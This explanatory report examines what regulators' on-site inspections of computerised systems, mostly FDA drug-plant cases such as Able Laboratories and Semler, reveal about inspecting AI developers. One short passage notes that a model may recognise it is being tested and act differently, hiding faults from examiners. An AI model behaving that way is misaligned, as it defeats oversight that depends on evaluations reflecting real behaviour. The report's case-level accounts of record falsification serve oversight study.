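# What on-site inspection can and cannot detect about AI system failures

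## What is an on-site inspection of a computer system?

In an on-site inspection, outsiders examine a system at the place where an organisation builds or runs it, with access to the organisation's records, staff and equipment. Governments have long sent inspectors into food factories, drug plants, laboratories and banks. As those places moved their work onto computers, inspectors had to examine the computers too, including the software that runs a tablet press, the database that holds test results, and the log that shows who changed a number. Inspectors could visit companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, and past inspections of ordinary computer systems are the main evidence on what they would find.

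Much of that evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects on a large scale and publishes many of its findings. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) puts the total at about 12,000 inspections a year in the United States and 3,000 abroad. Only a small share of these check drug quality: The Medicine Maker's *Tightened Surveillance* gives 972 for fiscal year 2024. FDA's catalogue listed 4,619 drug manufacturing sites worldwide that year, so there was roughly one such inspection for every five sites.

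Drug regulators use the term "computerised system" for software and hardware together with the people who use them and the procedures they follow. The definition is deliberately broad, so a system can have a serious fault even if its software is flawless, for example when six analysts share one password.

### From arrival to outcome

FDA investigators do not need a company's permission to enter a plant that makes drug tablets. The federal statute (govinfo, *§ 374. Inspection*) lets officers enter at reasonable times if they show their credentials and give written notice, and FDA's *CPG Sec. 130.100 Inspectional Authority; Refusal to Permit Inspection* states that consent is not the basis for an inspection. The agency can ask a court for a warrant when a firm resists, but it has seldom needed one. Fleder, then head of consumer litigation at the US Department of Justice, wrote that FDA sought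 warrants in only twelve of more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988.

Investigators come for one of three reasons, which FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2025* (2025) sets out:

- A routine (or "surveillance") inspection checks how well a firm is complying in general.
- A pre-approval inspection forms part of FDA's review of an application to sell a new product.
- A for-cause inspection follows a specific suspicion, such as a tip or a complaint.

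FDA does not make routine visits on a dependable schedule. Sweeney told a meeting covered by RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, that FDA had not managed to visit plants every two years, because it sends investigators where it thinks the risk is greatest. Pre-approval visits are not automatic either. But when one takes place, *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), FDA's instructions for these visits, requires investigators always to include a data integrity audit. Data integrity means that records are complete, accurate and traceable to whoever made them. The audit matters because FDA decides on a new drug largely from data that the applicant supplies.

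Before the visit, investigators read up on the plant's past inspections, complaints and recalls. They may also announce the visit in advance. Sweeney says the main reason is to make sure the right records and people are there. The drawback is that the firm gets time to prepare.

On arrival at a US plant, the investigators show their credentials to the most senior person present and issue the notice of inspection. What they do next depends on why they came. In an example from the FDA manual, someone has complained that workers fill in production records after the fact. The investigators may then go straight to the production floor, before any introductory meeting or tour, to see whether workers record each step as they do it.

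Investigators can read most of the firm's records, including trade secrets. They generally cannot demand financial, sales or pricing data, most personnel data, or research data that no regulation requires the firm to keep. The limit on research data hinders an investigator little in a tablet plant, but it would matter much more at a company whose product comes straight out of its research department.

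Before leaving the premises, the investigators hand over a Form 483 if they saw anything that in their judgment may break the law. The form lists their observations, and FDA trains its investigators to make each one "clear, specific and significant". In draft guidance on how drug makers should respond, FDA (2026) says that the form does not represent the agency's final findings and that replying is voluntary. Firms still have good reason to reply quickly. If a reply arrives within 15 business days, FDA plans to review it in detail before deciding what to do next. The agency will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to review a later reply.

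The investigator then writes a longer report with the supporting evidence, and the agency uses it to classify the inspection. FDA has three classifications:

| Classification | Meaning | Form 483? |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | Investigators found nothing objectionable | Usually none |
| Voluntary action indicated | They found objectionable conditions, but FDA leaves the firm to correct them | Usually issued |
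| Official action indicated | FDA staff recommend regulatory or administrative action | May be issued |

The last column follows FDA's *Inspections Database Frequently Asked Questions*. A plant can therefore receive a list of faults and still face no action. FDA's *Inspections Yield Valuable Results Regardless of Classification* describes the classification as reflecting the firm's compliance at the time of the inspection. According to an FDA report on its own performance, the agency aims to send the final classification letter within 90 days of the end of a drug inspection and to complete any official action within six months.

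Official action often means a warning letter, in which FDA publicly states significant violations and demands correction. If the problems remain, the agency can block imports, seize products, go to court for an injunction, negotiate a court-enforced settlement, or bring criminal charges, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA's One-Day Inspection Pilot* (2026). After a pre-approval inspection, FDA staff can recommend withholding approval, which may worry a firm more than any letter because the firm cannot sell the drug without approval.

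Some visits last only a day. In 2026, the FDA tested one-day inspections at low-risk sites. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities* reports that most ended with no action indicated, and that investigators stayed longer at some sites where they found something significant.

FDA warns that its public *Inspection Classification Database* leaves out pre-approval inspections and any inspection still awaiting a final enforcement action, so counts of outcomes based on it are incomplete.

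### What the rules require of computers

Investigators need a rule to hold a firm to, and for computers in drug plants there are three main ones.

The oldest and plainest rule is in Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.68). eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* lets a drug maker use computers that do their job satisfactorily, provided that it checks them routinely under a written programme and keeps records of the checks. The firm must also make sure that only authorised people can change its master production records. A parallel rule for medical gases, CustomsMobile's *§ 213.68*, adds that systems which record, store or use data "shall be appropriately validated". Validation is documented evidence that a system or process does what its owner intends. The software must work, and the firm must be able to show an investigator how it knows that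 it does.

21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions on which FDA will accept electronic records and signatures in place of paper and ink. An electronic record here means the original data held in the system, not a printout or summary of it. Firms must validate the systems that hold these records, restrict who can use them, and be able to give FDA accurate copies of the records. They must also keep an audit trail, which is an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. A correction may not hide the earlier entry. A signature must include the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as that the signer reviewed or approved the result.

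The European counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The 2011 version also requires validation, but it is less strict about audit trails, which firms should consider building in based on a risk assessment. Regulators are now rewriting it. According to *Annex 11 Draft*, European inspectors and an international network of drug inspectorates drafted a new text and put it out for comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025, along with a first annex on AI. The draft has stronger requirements on audit trails, signatures, security and the oversight of suppliers, according to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April 2026 conference that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. The 2011 text was still in force then.

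Suppose an analyst at the tablet plant measures how much active ingredient a batch contains. The batch passes if the result is between 95% and 105% of the amount on the label. She types in the weight of her sample as 251.0 milligrams, and the software calculates 94.2%, a fail. Then she notices that the balance showed 241.0. She corrects the weight, and the software recalculates the result as 98.1%, a pass. Her supervisor reviews the result and signs it electronically.

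The electronic record is everything the system holds: the instrument's raw signal, both weights, both calculations and the signature. The audit trail records that this analyst changed 251.0 to 241.0 at 14:32 and, in a well-run laboratory, includes her reason. The validation file contains the tests the firm used to show, before anyone relied on the software, that it calculates correctly and that an analyst cannot switch off the audit trail.

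A printout of the final result shows 98.1% and a signature. It would look the same if the analyst had made up the second weight to make a failing batch pass. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to open the record, find the change, and compare it with something the analyst could not easily alter, such as the balance's own memory. Much of the work of inspecting computerised systems consists of comparisons like this.

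### What an inspection is not

Regulators have other ways to check on a firm, and people easily mix them up with inspection.

In a desk review, officials read documents that the firm sends them. FDA can legally require drug plants to provide records before a visit or instead of one. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a Brazilian company that received a warning letter for not answering such a request. FDA also uses desk reviews to avoid travel. When assessing a new drug, FDA staff first consider whether they already know enough about the plant, then whether records, a foreign regulator's report or a video session could fill the gap. They send a team only if these are not enough. A desk reviewer can check whether documents are complete and consistent with one another, but the firm gathers those documents, and the reviewer cannot examine equipment,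 such as a laboratory balance, in person.

Testing a product means measuring the tablet itself, as FDA laboratories do with samples that investigators collect. A test gives direct evidence about the tablets in the sample, but not about whether the firm threw away earlier test results or whether next month's batch will be as good. The nearest equivalent for AI is to put questions to a model and study its answers. A tester who can do only that has black-box access. A tester with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings and, in some arrangements, its training data. An inspector may run either kind of test during a visit, but the visit also gives access to the records, staff and equipment around the model.

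An inspector leaves when the inspection ends, unlike an embedded evaluator, who is an outside assessor working inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

### Four kinds of AI failure

How useful an inspection is depends heavily on what has gone wrong. Take an invented company that sells pharmacies a chatbot which answers questions about medicines. Here are four quite different ways in which it could fail:

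- A missing control: a safeguard that ought to exist does not. Any engineer at the company can replace the model behind the chatbot with a new version, and nobody else has to approve the change or test the result.
- A false or missing record: the company's paperwork does not match what happened. A report states that staff tested the released version for dangerous advice. In fact they tested an earlier version and changed the version number on the report.
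- A fault already visible in logs or complaints: the evidence exists, and nobody has acted on it. The chatbot mixes up two drugs with similar names. Forty pharmacists have written in about it, and their messages sit in a queue that no one reads.
- A behaviour that is rare or appears only under certain conditions: the chatbot gives sound advice in almost every conversation, but in very long ones it stops warning about overdoses. No record mentions this, because nobody has noticed it yet.

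Unlike a tablet, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave differently from how it behaves with customers, in which case the examination itself hides the fault.

A single fault can move from one of these groups to another. The missing overdose warning becomes a fault visible in complaints once enough pharmacists have encountered it. If an employee deletes the complaints, the company also has a missing record.

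## What have inspectors caught in computer systems?

Inspectors have mostly caught missing controls and false or missing records. FDA investigators have found analysts sharing one password, audit trails that someone had switched off, failed test results in a computer's recycle bin, and reports of tests that never took place. In most of these cases the software worked roughly as intended, and the problem was what people did, or could have done, with it.

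### How investigators trace a result

As described earlier, the analyst at the tablet plant changed a failing 94.2% to a passing 98.1%. An investigator checking that figure starts from the certificate of analysis, the firm's report of a batch's test results, and asks for the electronic record behind it. It is best to open the record on the laboratory's own computer, because the firm chooses what goes into a printout.

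Inspectors sometimes find that records are missing. In April 2013, FDA investigators visited Canton Laboratories, which makes active drug ingredients in Vadodara, India. Analysts there said they had used one instrument, an atomic absorption spectrophotometer, for more than 400 analyses. The investigators found only 38 raw data files on its hard drive, according to FDA's warning letter, quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA slams Indian lab for lack of raw data* (2014). Canton had not stored the data anywhere else, and its analysts could delete and overwrite files. Nobody could tell from the computer alone whether someone had erased the other results or analysts had never run some of the tests. FDA treated every result without raw data as doubtful.

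Several Canton employees confirmed that the firm had never done the microbial tests whose results it printed on its certificates, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA says Indian drugmaker made up data for API tests*. FDAnews' *Indian API Maker Warned for Recordkeeping, Batch Testing Violations* reports that three batches were involved and that many of the violations were repeat offences. FDA had seen a similar problem with other tests at Canton in July 2008, according to Friedman (2014), in *Canton Laboratories Pvt. Ltd, India Receives Warning Letter*.

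When a record does exist, the investigator compares it with the certificate, and then with other records of the same work, such as the analyst's notebook or the instrument's logbook. FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), a warning letter to a drug maker in Illinois, describes an infrared instrument whose audit trail was blank from 23 to 30 September 2025, although its daily usage log had entries for drug tests in the same week. An analyst told the investigators that the system often crashed. The gap may therefore be innocent, but frequent crashes are still a concern, and FDA criticised the firm for not properly working out what they had affected.

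Audit trails can also reveal deleted tests. At the Chongqing Pharmaceutical Research Institute in China, investigators saw from audit trails that the company had deleted whole series of tests. *FDA Warns China API Manufacturer for Data Integrity Violations* (Mezher, 2017) reports that FDA found evidence that the company routinely deleted failing results so that batches would meet their specifications. According to RAPS, USV, an Indian drug maker, found 25 deleted results in the audit trails of two sterility-testing instruments after FDA investigators had raised the problem.

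Investigators also check for changes to a computer's clock, because an analyst who sets it back can repeat a failed test and make the second attempt look like the first. Ofni Systems' *Data Integrity* quotes an FDA warning letter about analysts who admitted to setting the clock back and repeating analyses. The investigators had noticed the changed time settings in the audit trail, but they could not recover the original results, which the analysts had overwritten or deleted.

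### Tests that nobody reported

Many of these cases involve a chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its ingredients and measures each one. The analyst injects samples one after another, and the software stores a separate result for each injection, so a dishonest laboratory can easily cheat by injecting the same sample several times and reporting only the result it likes.

An investigator can catch deleted data by counting injections and looking for any missing from the report. At Hisun, a Chinese maker of active drug ingredients, someone had deleted the data for 17 of 61 injections from a sequence the firm had reported. RAPS reports that an FDA investigator found the deleted data in a backup folder. One of Hisun's analysts said a former employee had disabled the audit trails.

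Inspectors can find deleted files that are still in a computer's recycle bin. *Inspection Trends* (Mrak, 2015), a talk by an FDA investigator, quotes a warning letter to a laboratory where FDA investigators found multiple copies of raw data files in the recycle bin, even though notes on two computer monitors read "Do Not Delete Any Data".

Ava's case was subtler because the firm had a reason for its extra tests. Analysts ran "trial injections" of real drug samples from set positions in the instrument, supposedly to check that the equipment was ready. In one instance, the first trial result fell outside the permitted range. The analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the injections from the official position and reported the result, which was within the range. Nobody investigated the failure, and the laboratory notebook had no record of how the analyst had prepared the failing samples.

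Ava blamed the operator for not recording the trial or telling a supervisor. But the firm's written procedure for its gas chromatograph called for a trial injection and classified the result as "for information purposes" rather than as raw data. FDA found this particularly concerning, because staff who followed the procedure would in effect be breaking the rules. Ava removed the trial injection from its liquid chromatograph procedure in 2022, but analysts kept doing it. The firm had not saved the results of the trials on its active ingredients, but almost two years of injections were still listed in the system's activity log. When concealment fails, it is often because people removed the result but left a trace of it elsewhere in the system.

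### Who could have changed the record, and who tested the software?

Investigators also check user accounts, because even when they find no deleted files, the record is weak evidence if the analysts could have altered it without leaving a trace. Ava's analysts shared one username and password on a liquid chromatograph, so an audit trail could not have shown which of them made a change. They also had administrator privileges that let them modify and delete data. At an American testing laboratory, analysts could even turn the audit trail on and off, according to FDA's *Adamson Analytical Laboratories Inc* (2021).

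Findings like these show that people could have tampered, but they do not prove that anyone did. FDA still cites them because the rule requires the control itself.

Finally, inspectors can ask for the validation file and the record of changes since, and check whether anyone tested the software again after the last update. Ava told FDA that a software update had let users get around the access restrictions, and that the firm had since switched off automatic updates. If that is right, the system lost an important control without anyone at the firm deciding to remove it. In a related case, a medical device maker had not validated that its complaint-logging software would stop employees from deleting records, according to an FDA letter that Ofni Systems quotes.

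On the production floor, investigators can compare the record with the work as it happens. Simone Pitts, an FDA drug investigator, told a conference that investigators would be "camping out and watching your process". Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*, reports Pitts's reasoning that workers start out on their best behaviour, then forget and return to their normal routine. Paper records still matter. Mrak mentions torn batch records in a trash can, which led investigators to batches that had failed a test of whether the ingredients were evenly mixed.

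### Semler: a spreadsheet on the server

Semler Research Center, in Bangalore, India, tested generic drugs for other companies. In a typical study, volunteers take either the original medicine or the generic, and the laboratory measures how much of the drug is in their blood at set times. If the levels are close enough for the two medicines, regulators accept that the generic works the same way.

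Two FDA investigators and two FDA pharmacologists inspected Semler from 29 September to 9 October 2015. The first observation in the Form 483 from that visit (FDA, 2015) was that Semler's server held an Excel spreadsheet describing swaps of blood plasma samples. For example, samples from subject 10, who had taken the original drug, were to replace those from subject 41, who had taken the generic. A laboratory that does this is comparing the original drug with itself, so the generic passes.

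The FDA team tested the spreadsheet because, on its own, it might have been a joke, a draft or a plant. It listed 20 pairs of subjects for one study. The team asked Semler to plot the drug concentrations over time for each pair, using Semler's own data. The two curves in each pair were almost identical, FDA wrote in its April 2016 letter to the company, and Semler could not explain why. People absorb and clear a drug at different rates, so one close match might be chance, but 20 are very hard to explain that way.

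The team found other problems by comparing records that were supposed to agree. A study report stated that Semler had excluded 19 samples of eye fluid because blood had contaminated them, but according to emails between Semler and the study's sponsor, only 2 of the 19 were contaminated. The team also found that analysts could delete and rename raw data on some instruments, that audit trails were missing for several months, and that discarded worksheets lay in a pile of trash on the laboratory floor.

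Semler disputed the main finding, arguing that it had reanalysed some of the samples and got consistent results, which would have been impossible after a swap. FDA disagreed. In a later lawsuit, according to RAPS, Semler said it believed somebody had planted the spreadsheet, and that an independent audit had found no manipulation. According to FDA, the auditors found no direct evidence of swapping, but they saw the same odd patterns in the data and could not find a biological explanation for them.

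The planting theory is also weak because it would explain how the file got onto the server but not why Semler's own measurements matched it.

FDA (2016) told drug companies that Semler's studies were unacceptable and that the companies would have to repeat them. It also changed the official rating of generics already on sale to indicate that the data were insufficient to show that pharmacists could substitute them for the original drugs. According to Pink Sheet, FDA had not identified any reports from patients or doctors that raised serious safety concerns about these drugs. So the inspection showed that the evidence for the drugs was unreliable, not that the drugs were harmful.

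### Two warning letters from 2025

More recent cases are similar. In September 2024, FDA investigators spent five days at International Laboratories Corp in Thailand. The laboratory manager told them that the firm had fabricated several laboratory investigations, the follow-up work a firm should do when a test goes wrong. FDA's *International Laboratories Corp MARCS-CMS 698522* (2025) reports that a senior quality manager confirmed that staff had made up the documents to prepare for FDA's visit. The investigators also found many deleted raw data files. Analysts had access rights that let them alter data, including the date and time of a test.

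The confession is important because a well-made false document can agree with everything else in a file. The quickest way to expose it may be to ask the person who was supposed to have done the work. Canton's employees revealed its untested batches in the same way. Investigators can ask because they are in the building with the staff, but they depend on someone being willing to tell the truth.

That same month, another team visited Mentha & Allied Products, an Indian maker of active ingredients. The firm's written procedure was to copy its laboratory data to a cloud server, but the data went to a second hard drive in the same computer, and that drive was corrupted. According to FDA's *Mentha & Allied Products Private Ltd. MARCS-CMS 700242* (2025), the corruption may have affected chromatography data from February to September 2024. The firm had sent the drive to a contractor for data recovery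 but had not identified which data were at risk.

No one at Mentha seems to have needed to lie for this to happen. A desk reviewer who read only the backup procedure would have found it sensible, but the investigators learned more by checking where the files went.

Operators at Mentha wrote data for the first stage of processing on loose sheets, copied it into the official batch record, and did not keep the sheets. The official record may have been accurate, but nobody could check it against the originals.

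### How often FDA cites computer faults

The FDA publishes yearly spreadsheets that count how often its investigators cited each rule on a Form 483. The relevant rule for computers in drug plants is 211.68(b), which covers unauthorised changes to records, checks on computer inputs and outputs, and backups.

*Navigating USFDA Inspectional Observations* (Johnson, Veeranna and Maanvizhi, 2025) adds up the counts for fiscal years 2019 to 2022. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* tabulates the fiscal year 2025 spreadsheet. The table gives the computer rule and the five drug manufacturing rules that investigators cited most in both periods.

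| Rule | Main problem | 2019–2022 (four years) | 2025 (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211.22(d) | Quality unit's procedures unwritten or not followed | 406 | 243 |
| 211.192 | Poor investigation of failures | 257 | 164 |
| 211.160(b) | Unsound laboratory controls | 226 | 121 |
| 211.100(a) | No adequate written production procedures | 189 | 162 |
| 211.67(a) | Poor cleaning or maintenance | 160 | 95 |
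| 211.68(b) | Poor control of computers | 133 | 87 |

Inspectors therefore cite computer control regularly, though far less often than the most common problem. These citations made up about 3% of the 2,837 drug citations in 2025. For the earlier period, Johnson and colleagues report 1,809 Form 483s for drugs. If no form included the computer citation twice, about one form in fourteen had it.

These figures understate how often investigators found untrustworthy electronic records. The spreadsheets list citations by rule, and no single rule corresponds to data integrity. When a firm hides or invents test results, FDA often cites 211.194(a), which requires laboratory records to include complete data from all tests, as it did for both Ava and International Laboratories. On the other hand, some 211.68(b) citations may concern a missing backup or an unchecked calculation, with no suspicion of dishonesty.

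Computer faults seem to matter more in serious cases. According to Mrak's slides, 211.68(b) was not among the ten provisions that investigators cited most often on Form 483s in any fiscal year from 2011 to 2014. Yet in warning letters from fiscal years 2014 and 2015, it ranked first among the rules on facilities and equipment, ahead of a cleaning rule that had been in the Form 483 top ten every year. Either investigators found computer faults mainly at the worst plants, or FDA considered the faults serious enough to follow a Form 483 with a warning letter.

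Medical device makers had a separate rule, 820.70(i), which required them to validate software used in production or in their quality systems. It was not among the ten most-cited device rules in 2019–2022 or in 2025. The rule in tenth place had 118 citations in 2019–2022, and the one in tenth place in 2025 had 50, so 820.70(i) had no more than that in each period. Its share in 2025 was therefore less than 2% of the 2,660 device citations. Inadequate complaint handling had 211 citations that year.

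### Which kinds of failure dominate?

Nearly everything inspectors found in these cases was a missing control or a false or missing record, and the two often occurred together. Canton's analysts could delete files, and most of the files that should have existed were gone. When investigators find a missing control, they tend to look for signs that someone has taken advantage of it.

The next category is faults already visible in logs or complaints. From 2012 to 2014, several of Hisun's customers complained that ingredients they had bought failed microbial tests on arrival. Ava had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails, so evidence of its analysts' conduct could go unread. The device figures suggest that investigators often examine complaint handling, but a citation for a poor complaint procedure does not prove that a particular complaint revealed a real fault.

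None of the cases clearly involves a rare or conditional behaviour that nobody at the firm had noticed. The closest is Ava's infrared system, which crashed from time to time, but the analyst already knew about the crashes. This is not surprising, because investigators have days or perhaps weeks, and they work mainly from records and what staff tell them. If a program miscalculates one result in 50,000 and nobody has noticed, there is no complaint to read and no deleted file to recover. An investigator can still find that the firm never ran the test that would have exposed the error. Catching that missing control is useful, but the error itself may stay hidden.

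The choice of cases explains some of this pattern. FDA was looking for unreliable records, and these cases are some of its more striking successes.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

The 87 citations do not measure how many drug plants have poor control of their computers.

FDA chooses plants to inspect by risk or on suspicion, not at random. International Laboratories is an extreme case. Before the 2024 visit, FDA had already sent the firm a warning letter about similar violations and put it on an import alert, which allows border officials to hold its products. What investigators found there therefore can't be taken as typical of drug plants in Thailand or elsewhere. Plants that receive warning letters are an even more selective group. RAPS reports that FDA issued 105 such letters to human drug plants over quality problems in fiscal year 2024, a year with 972 drug quality inspections.

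The counts also rise and fall with the number of visits. During the pandemic, inspections of drug makers fell from 2,611 in fiscal year 2019 to 960 in 2021, and Form 483s for drugs fell from 779 to 215, according to Johnson and colleagues. The drop in forms did not mean that drug plants had improved. Between 2024 and 2025, citations of the most common drug rule rose by about a third, from 184 to 243. Inspections rose by 28% over the same period, to 1,248, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*.

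Even percentages can mislead. In fiscal year 2025, 21.6% of inspections in the United States ended with official action indicated, compared with 8.0% in China. FDA ran a statistical test and found that results differed between regions by more than chance would explain. But the test can't show whether the Chinese plants were better run, whether FDA had picked a different mix of plants, or whether investigators in China saw less.

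Citation counts also depend on what investigators look for. A new quality rule for medical devices, with a heavy emphasis on risk management, took effect on 2 February 2026. After about 100 inspections under it, risk management was the top observation, an FDA official said in RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*. This probably reflects the rule's emphasis rather than a decline in how well device makers manage risk. Similarly, 211.68(b) rose from outside the top ten in 2011–2014 to sixth place in 2025 probably both because plants came to rely more on computers and because investigators became more interested in them.

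The form-writing software also affects the totals. Investigators select citations from a preset list, and FDA's *Inspectional Observations and Citations* says the list does not cover every rule the agency enforces. When a rule is not on the list, investigators write the form by hand, and FDA's *Inspection Observations* warns that the yearly spreadsheets omit handwritten forms. Johnson and colleagues' figures also exclude pre-approval inspections, which include compulsory data integrity audits.

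To estimate a real failure rate, FDA would have to inspect a random sample of plants and have every investigator look for the same things with the same care. The existing data can show that a type of fault occurs and that investigators can find it, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is. They also omit the faults that investigators missed, such as those at the generic drug maker Able Laboratories. Mrak recalled a respected colleague's estimate from 1991 that a routine inspection covers about 5% of a manufacturer's operations.

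## What slipped past inspectors, and how did it come to light?

For about six years, staff at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, falsified test results. FDA investigators visited repeatedly and missed the fraud, although the laboratory's computer had kept the original results. The FDA found it only after people inside the company spoke up. In other cases, inspectors missed blood-testing machines behind a closed door, implausible trial data and faulty software in hospital pumps, which came to light in different ways.

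### Able before the tip

Able's net sales rose from $53.9 million in 2002 to over $103 million in 2004, which the company attributed to new FDA approvals. Those figures come from a complaint that the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2007), filed against Shashikant Shah, Able's former head of quality. The SEC alleged that Shah had known of the fraud since at least the end of 1999 and sold shares while he knew.

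Prosecutors gave similar dates. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, the charge against a laboratory supervisor, described a conspiracy that ran from about 1999 to 19 May 2005. Its main purposes were to win FDA approval for new drugs and to hide failing results so that Able could keep selling its existing ones. By August 2007, six people from the quality control department had pleaded guilty. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reported that their plea agreements described a "secret project" directed from the top of the company.

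LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007) describes what the laboratory did when a sample failed. The laboratory first reinterpreted the existing data to get a better number. If that did not work, analysts retested the sample, and if it still failed, they took a new one. Only the passing results went into the reports.

Redica Systems' *Able Laboratories Inc. [South Plainfield / United States of America]*, an entry in a commercial database of inspection records, lists 13 known inspections of the plant, the last in June 2005. Several earlier visits were FDA pre-approval inspections, which Able passed. In *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, the laboratory consultant McDowall (2025) explains that Able passed because the investigators concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate, and not on the electronic records behind them.

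FDA's *Pre-Approval Inspections / Investigations* (2005), the instructions in force when the fraud came out, told field staff to verify "the authenticity and accuracy of the data" in each application. An investigator could compare the application with the laboratory notebook and believe he had done this. At Able the two would often have matched, because staff had put the false result in both.

FDA had cited problems at the plant. Redica's entry includes a Form 483 dated 22 February 2005 and the company's reply a month later. Fierce Biotech's *What prompted the recall at Able Labs?* therefore overstated the case when it relayed a newspaper report that FDA had repeatedly inspected Able without raising any concerns. Whatever the investigators cited did not stop the fraud, and Able went on shipping drugs for almost three months.

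FDA may also have had an earlier warning. Parker Waichman's *Able Laboratories Files Bankruptcy*, a web page from a law firm looking for clients, mentions an FDA warning letter in 2004, after Able failed to report 27 complaints of adverse reactions. The page is a weak source, but if it is right, FDA knew that Able handled safety information badly and still did not know that its test results were false.

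### Who told FDA?

The usual account is that a whistleblower tipped off FDA. LCGC Europe reports that an employee prompted the inspection by telling FDA about the company's practices. McDowall writes that FDA did not discover the fraud.

Another account gives the company more credit. *Able Laboratories Turns Toes Up*, a local business article, summarises a two-month investigation by the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper. A recently hired chemist found a bottle of tablets that had failed a shelf-life test and took it to the manager of quality assurance. She and three executives Able had brought in to open a new plant then told an FDA officer that supervisors and chemists had conspired to falsify tests. The company's bankruptcy lawyer said Able had "self-reported".

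According to the company's statement in Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Able suspends manufacturing, recalls all products*, Able recalled several products in the first months of 2005 because of improper laboratory practices, then notified the FDA and began an internal review.

These accounts may partly describe the same events, since a manager who reports her own company is both a whistleblower and part of a self-report. It is also unclear whether FDA was already investigating when the executives spoke to its officer. But in every account the decisive information came from inside the company, and in the Star-Ledger's account most of it came from newcomers. Longer-serving staff had reasons to keep quiet. According to the same article, 19 of the chemists were in the country on work visas and had to keep their jobs to stay.

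### What the computer had kept

Four FDA investigators arrived on 2 May 2005. Three days later Able announced that quarterly sales had risen by 43%. On 19 May it suspended all shipments, and its shares lost 75% of their value in a day. On 23 May it stopped manufacturing and recalled everything it sold.

The investigators stayed until 1 July, spending 29 days at the company. Their Form 483 listed 12 observations and put the recall at 3,184 batches (FDA, 2005). Able filed for bankruptcy that July and never resumed operations.

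This time the investigators read the chromatography data system, the software that controls the laboratory's chromatographs and calculates results from their signals. When an analyst reprocessed a data file, the software kept the earlier result and saved the new one under a separate identifier, so a file reprocessed three times held three results, with matching entries in an audit trail. According to LCGC Europe, if the system had kept only the final result, the investigators would have had to reconstruct each day's calculation settings and run the data again.

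One entry in the form concerns atenolol, a heart medicine. Able had stored tablets from a batch for three months at room temperature and then tested how well they dissolved. In a dissolution test, analysts put tablets in liquid and measure how much of the active ingredient has dissolved after a set time. At least 85% had to dissolve. The sixth tablet reached 30.9%. Able reported 102.8%. (A figure slightly above 100% is possible, because a tablet can contain a little more than the label states.)

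The 30.9% result could have come from a bad tablet, an analyst's mistake or faulty equipment. The rules require a laboratory to find out which, but Able did not investigate. It also had to alert FDA within three working days if a batch on the market failed its specification, and it sent no alert. This was a validation batch, which a firm makes to show that its manufacturing process works, so the false number also supported a false conclusion about the process.

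An investigator who saw only the report would have seen an ordinary pass, 102.8% against a minimum of 85%. She had to open the electronic record to find the 30.9% figure.

The form does not show how the atenolol figure was changed, but FDA worked out the method for some other products. In one batch of a painkiller, an analyst changed the recorded sample weight until a failing 89.9% became a passing 95.9%. The calculation divides the amount of drug measured by the weight of the sample, so recording a weight about 6% too low is enough to raise the result that much. The analyst in the invented tablet plant could have used the same method when she changed 251.0 milligrams to 241.0.

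In another batch, two tablets had dissolved to only 72.8% and 73.2%, but Able reported 98.5% and 96.9%. Somebody had cut and pasted the headings on the printed chromatograms, the instrument's charts, so that a reviewer would see all the injections in the right order. For a slow-release attention deficit disorder drug, staff lowered the numbers instead. The tablets had released about 49% of the drug in the first hour, but Able reported about 43%.

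False data had also misled FDA's reviewers at their desks. In March 2004 Able asked for permission to stop testing whether the ingredients of a painkiller were evenly mixed. FDA agreed that September, but Able had left the initial failing results out of its data. The investigators later found failing results for 12 batches, including one sample with more than twice the intended amount of one ingredient.

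Most of the evidence was there throughout the earlier inspections. McDowall writes that the audit trail had been on since Able installed the software and that users could not disable it, yet nobody read it. FDA's first observation criticised Able's quality unit for failing to review electronic data and audit trails, but FDA's investigators had made much the same mistake. R&D World's *Four CDS Compliance Lessons* (2007) reports that the agency later increased its training on falsified data.

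The earlier investigators should not be judged too harshly. A laboratory produces thousands of results, and according to LCGC Europe, the audit trails in many laboratory systems are nearly unreadable to anyone who doesn't know the software well. By contrast, the investigators of May 2005 knew there was something to find and had 29 days to look.

### Theranos: the room downstairs

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Its laboratory used both ordinary commercial analysers and the company's own machine, the Edison.

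The journalist John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) describes a visit by an inspector from California's health department in late 2013. She saw the upstairs laboratory, which held the commercial analysers, and found fairly minor problems. The Edisons were downstairs, and the company's second-in-command, Ramesh Balwani, told staff not to enter or leave that room while she was in the building. This account rests on what former employees told Carreyrou, so it is weaker evidence than a Form 483. If it is right, the inspector never saw the Edisons, which most needed inspection.

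The next inspection, by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, began in September 2015 and ended in November. In January 2016, CMS wrote to the company that problems in its blood testing posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". The inspectors also reported that the Edison had repeatedly failed quality-control checks. In July 2016, CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

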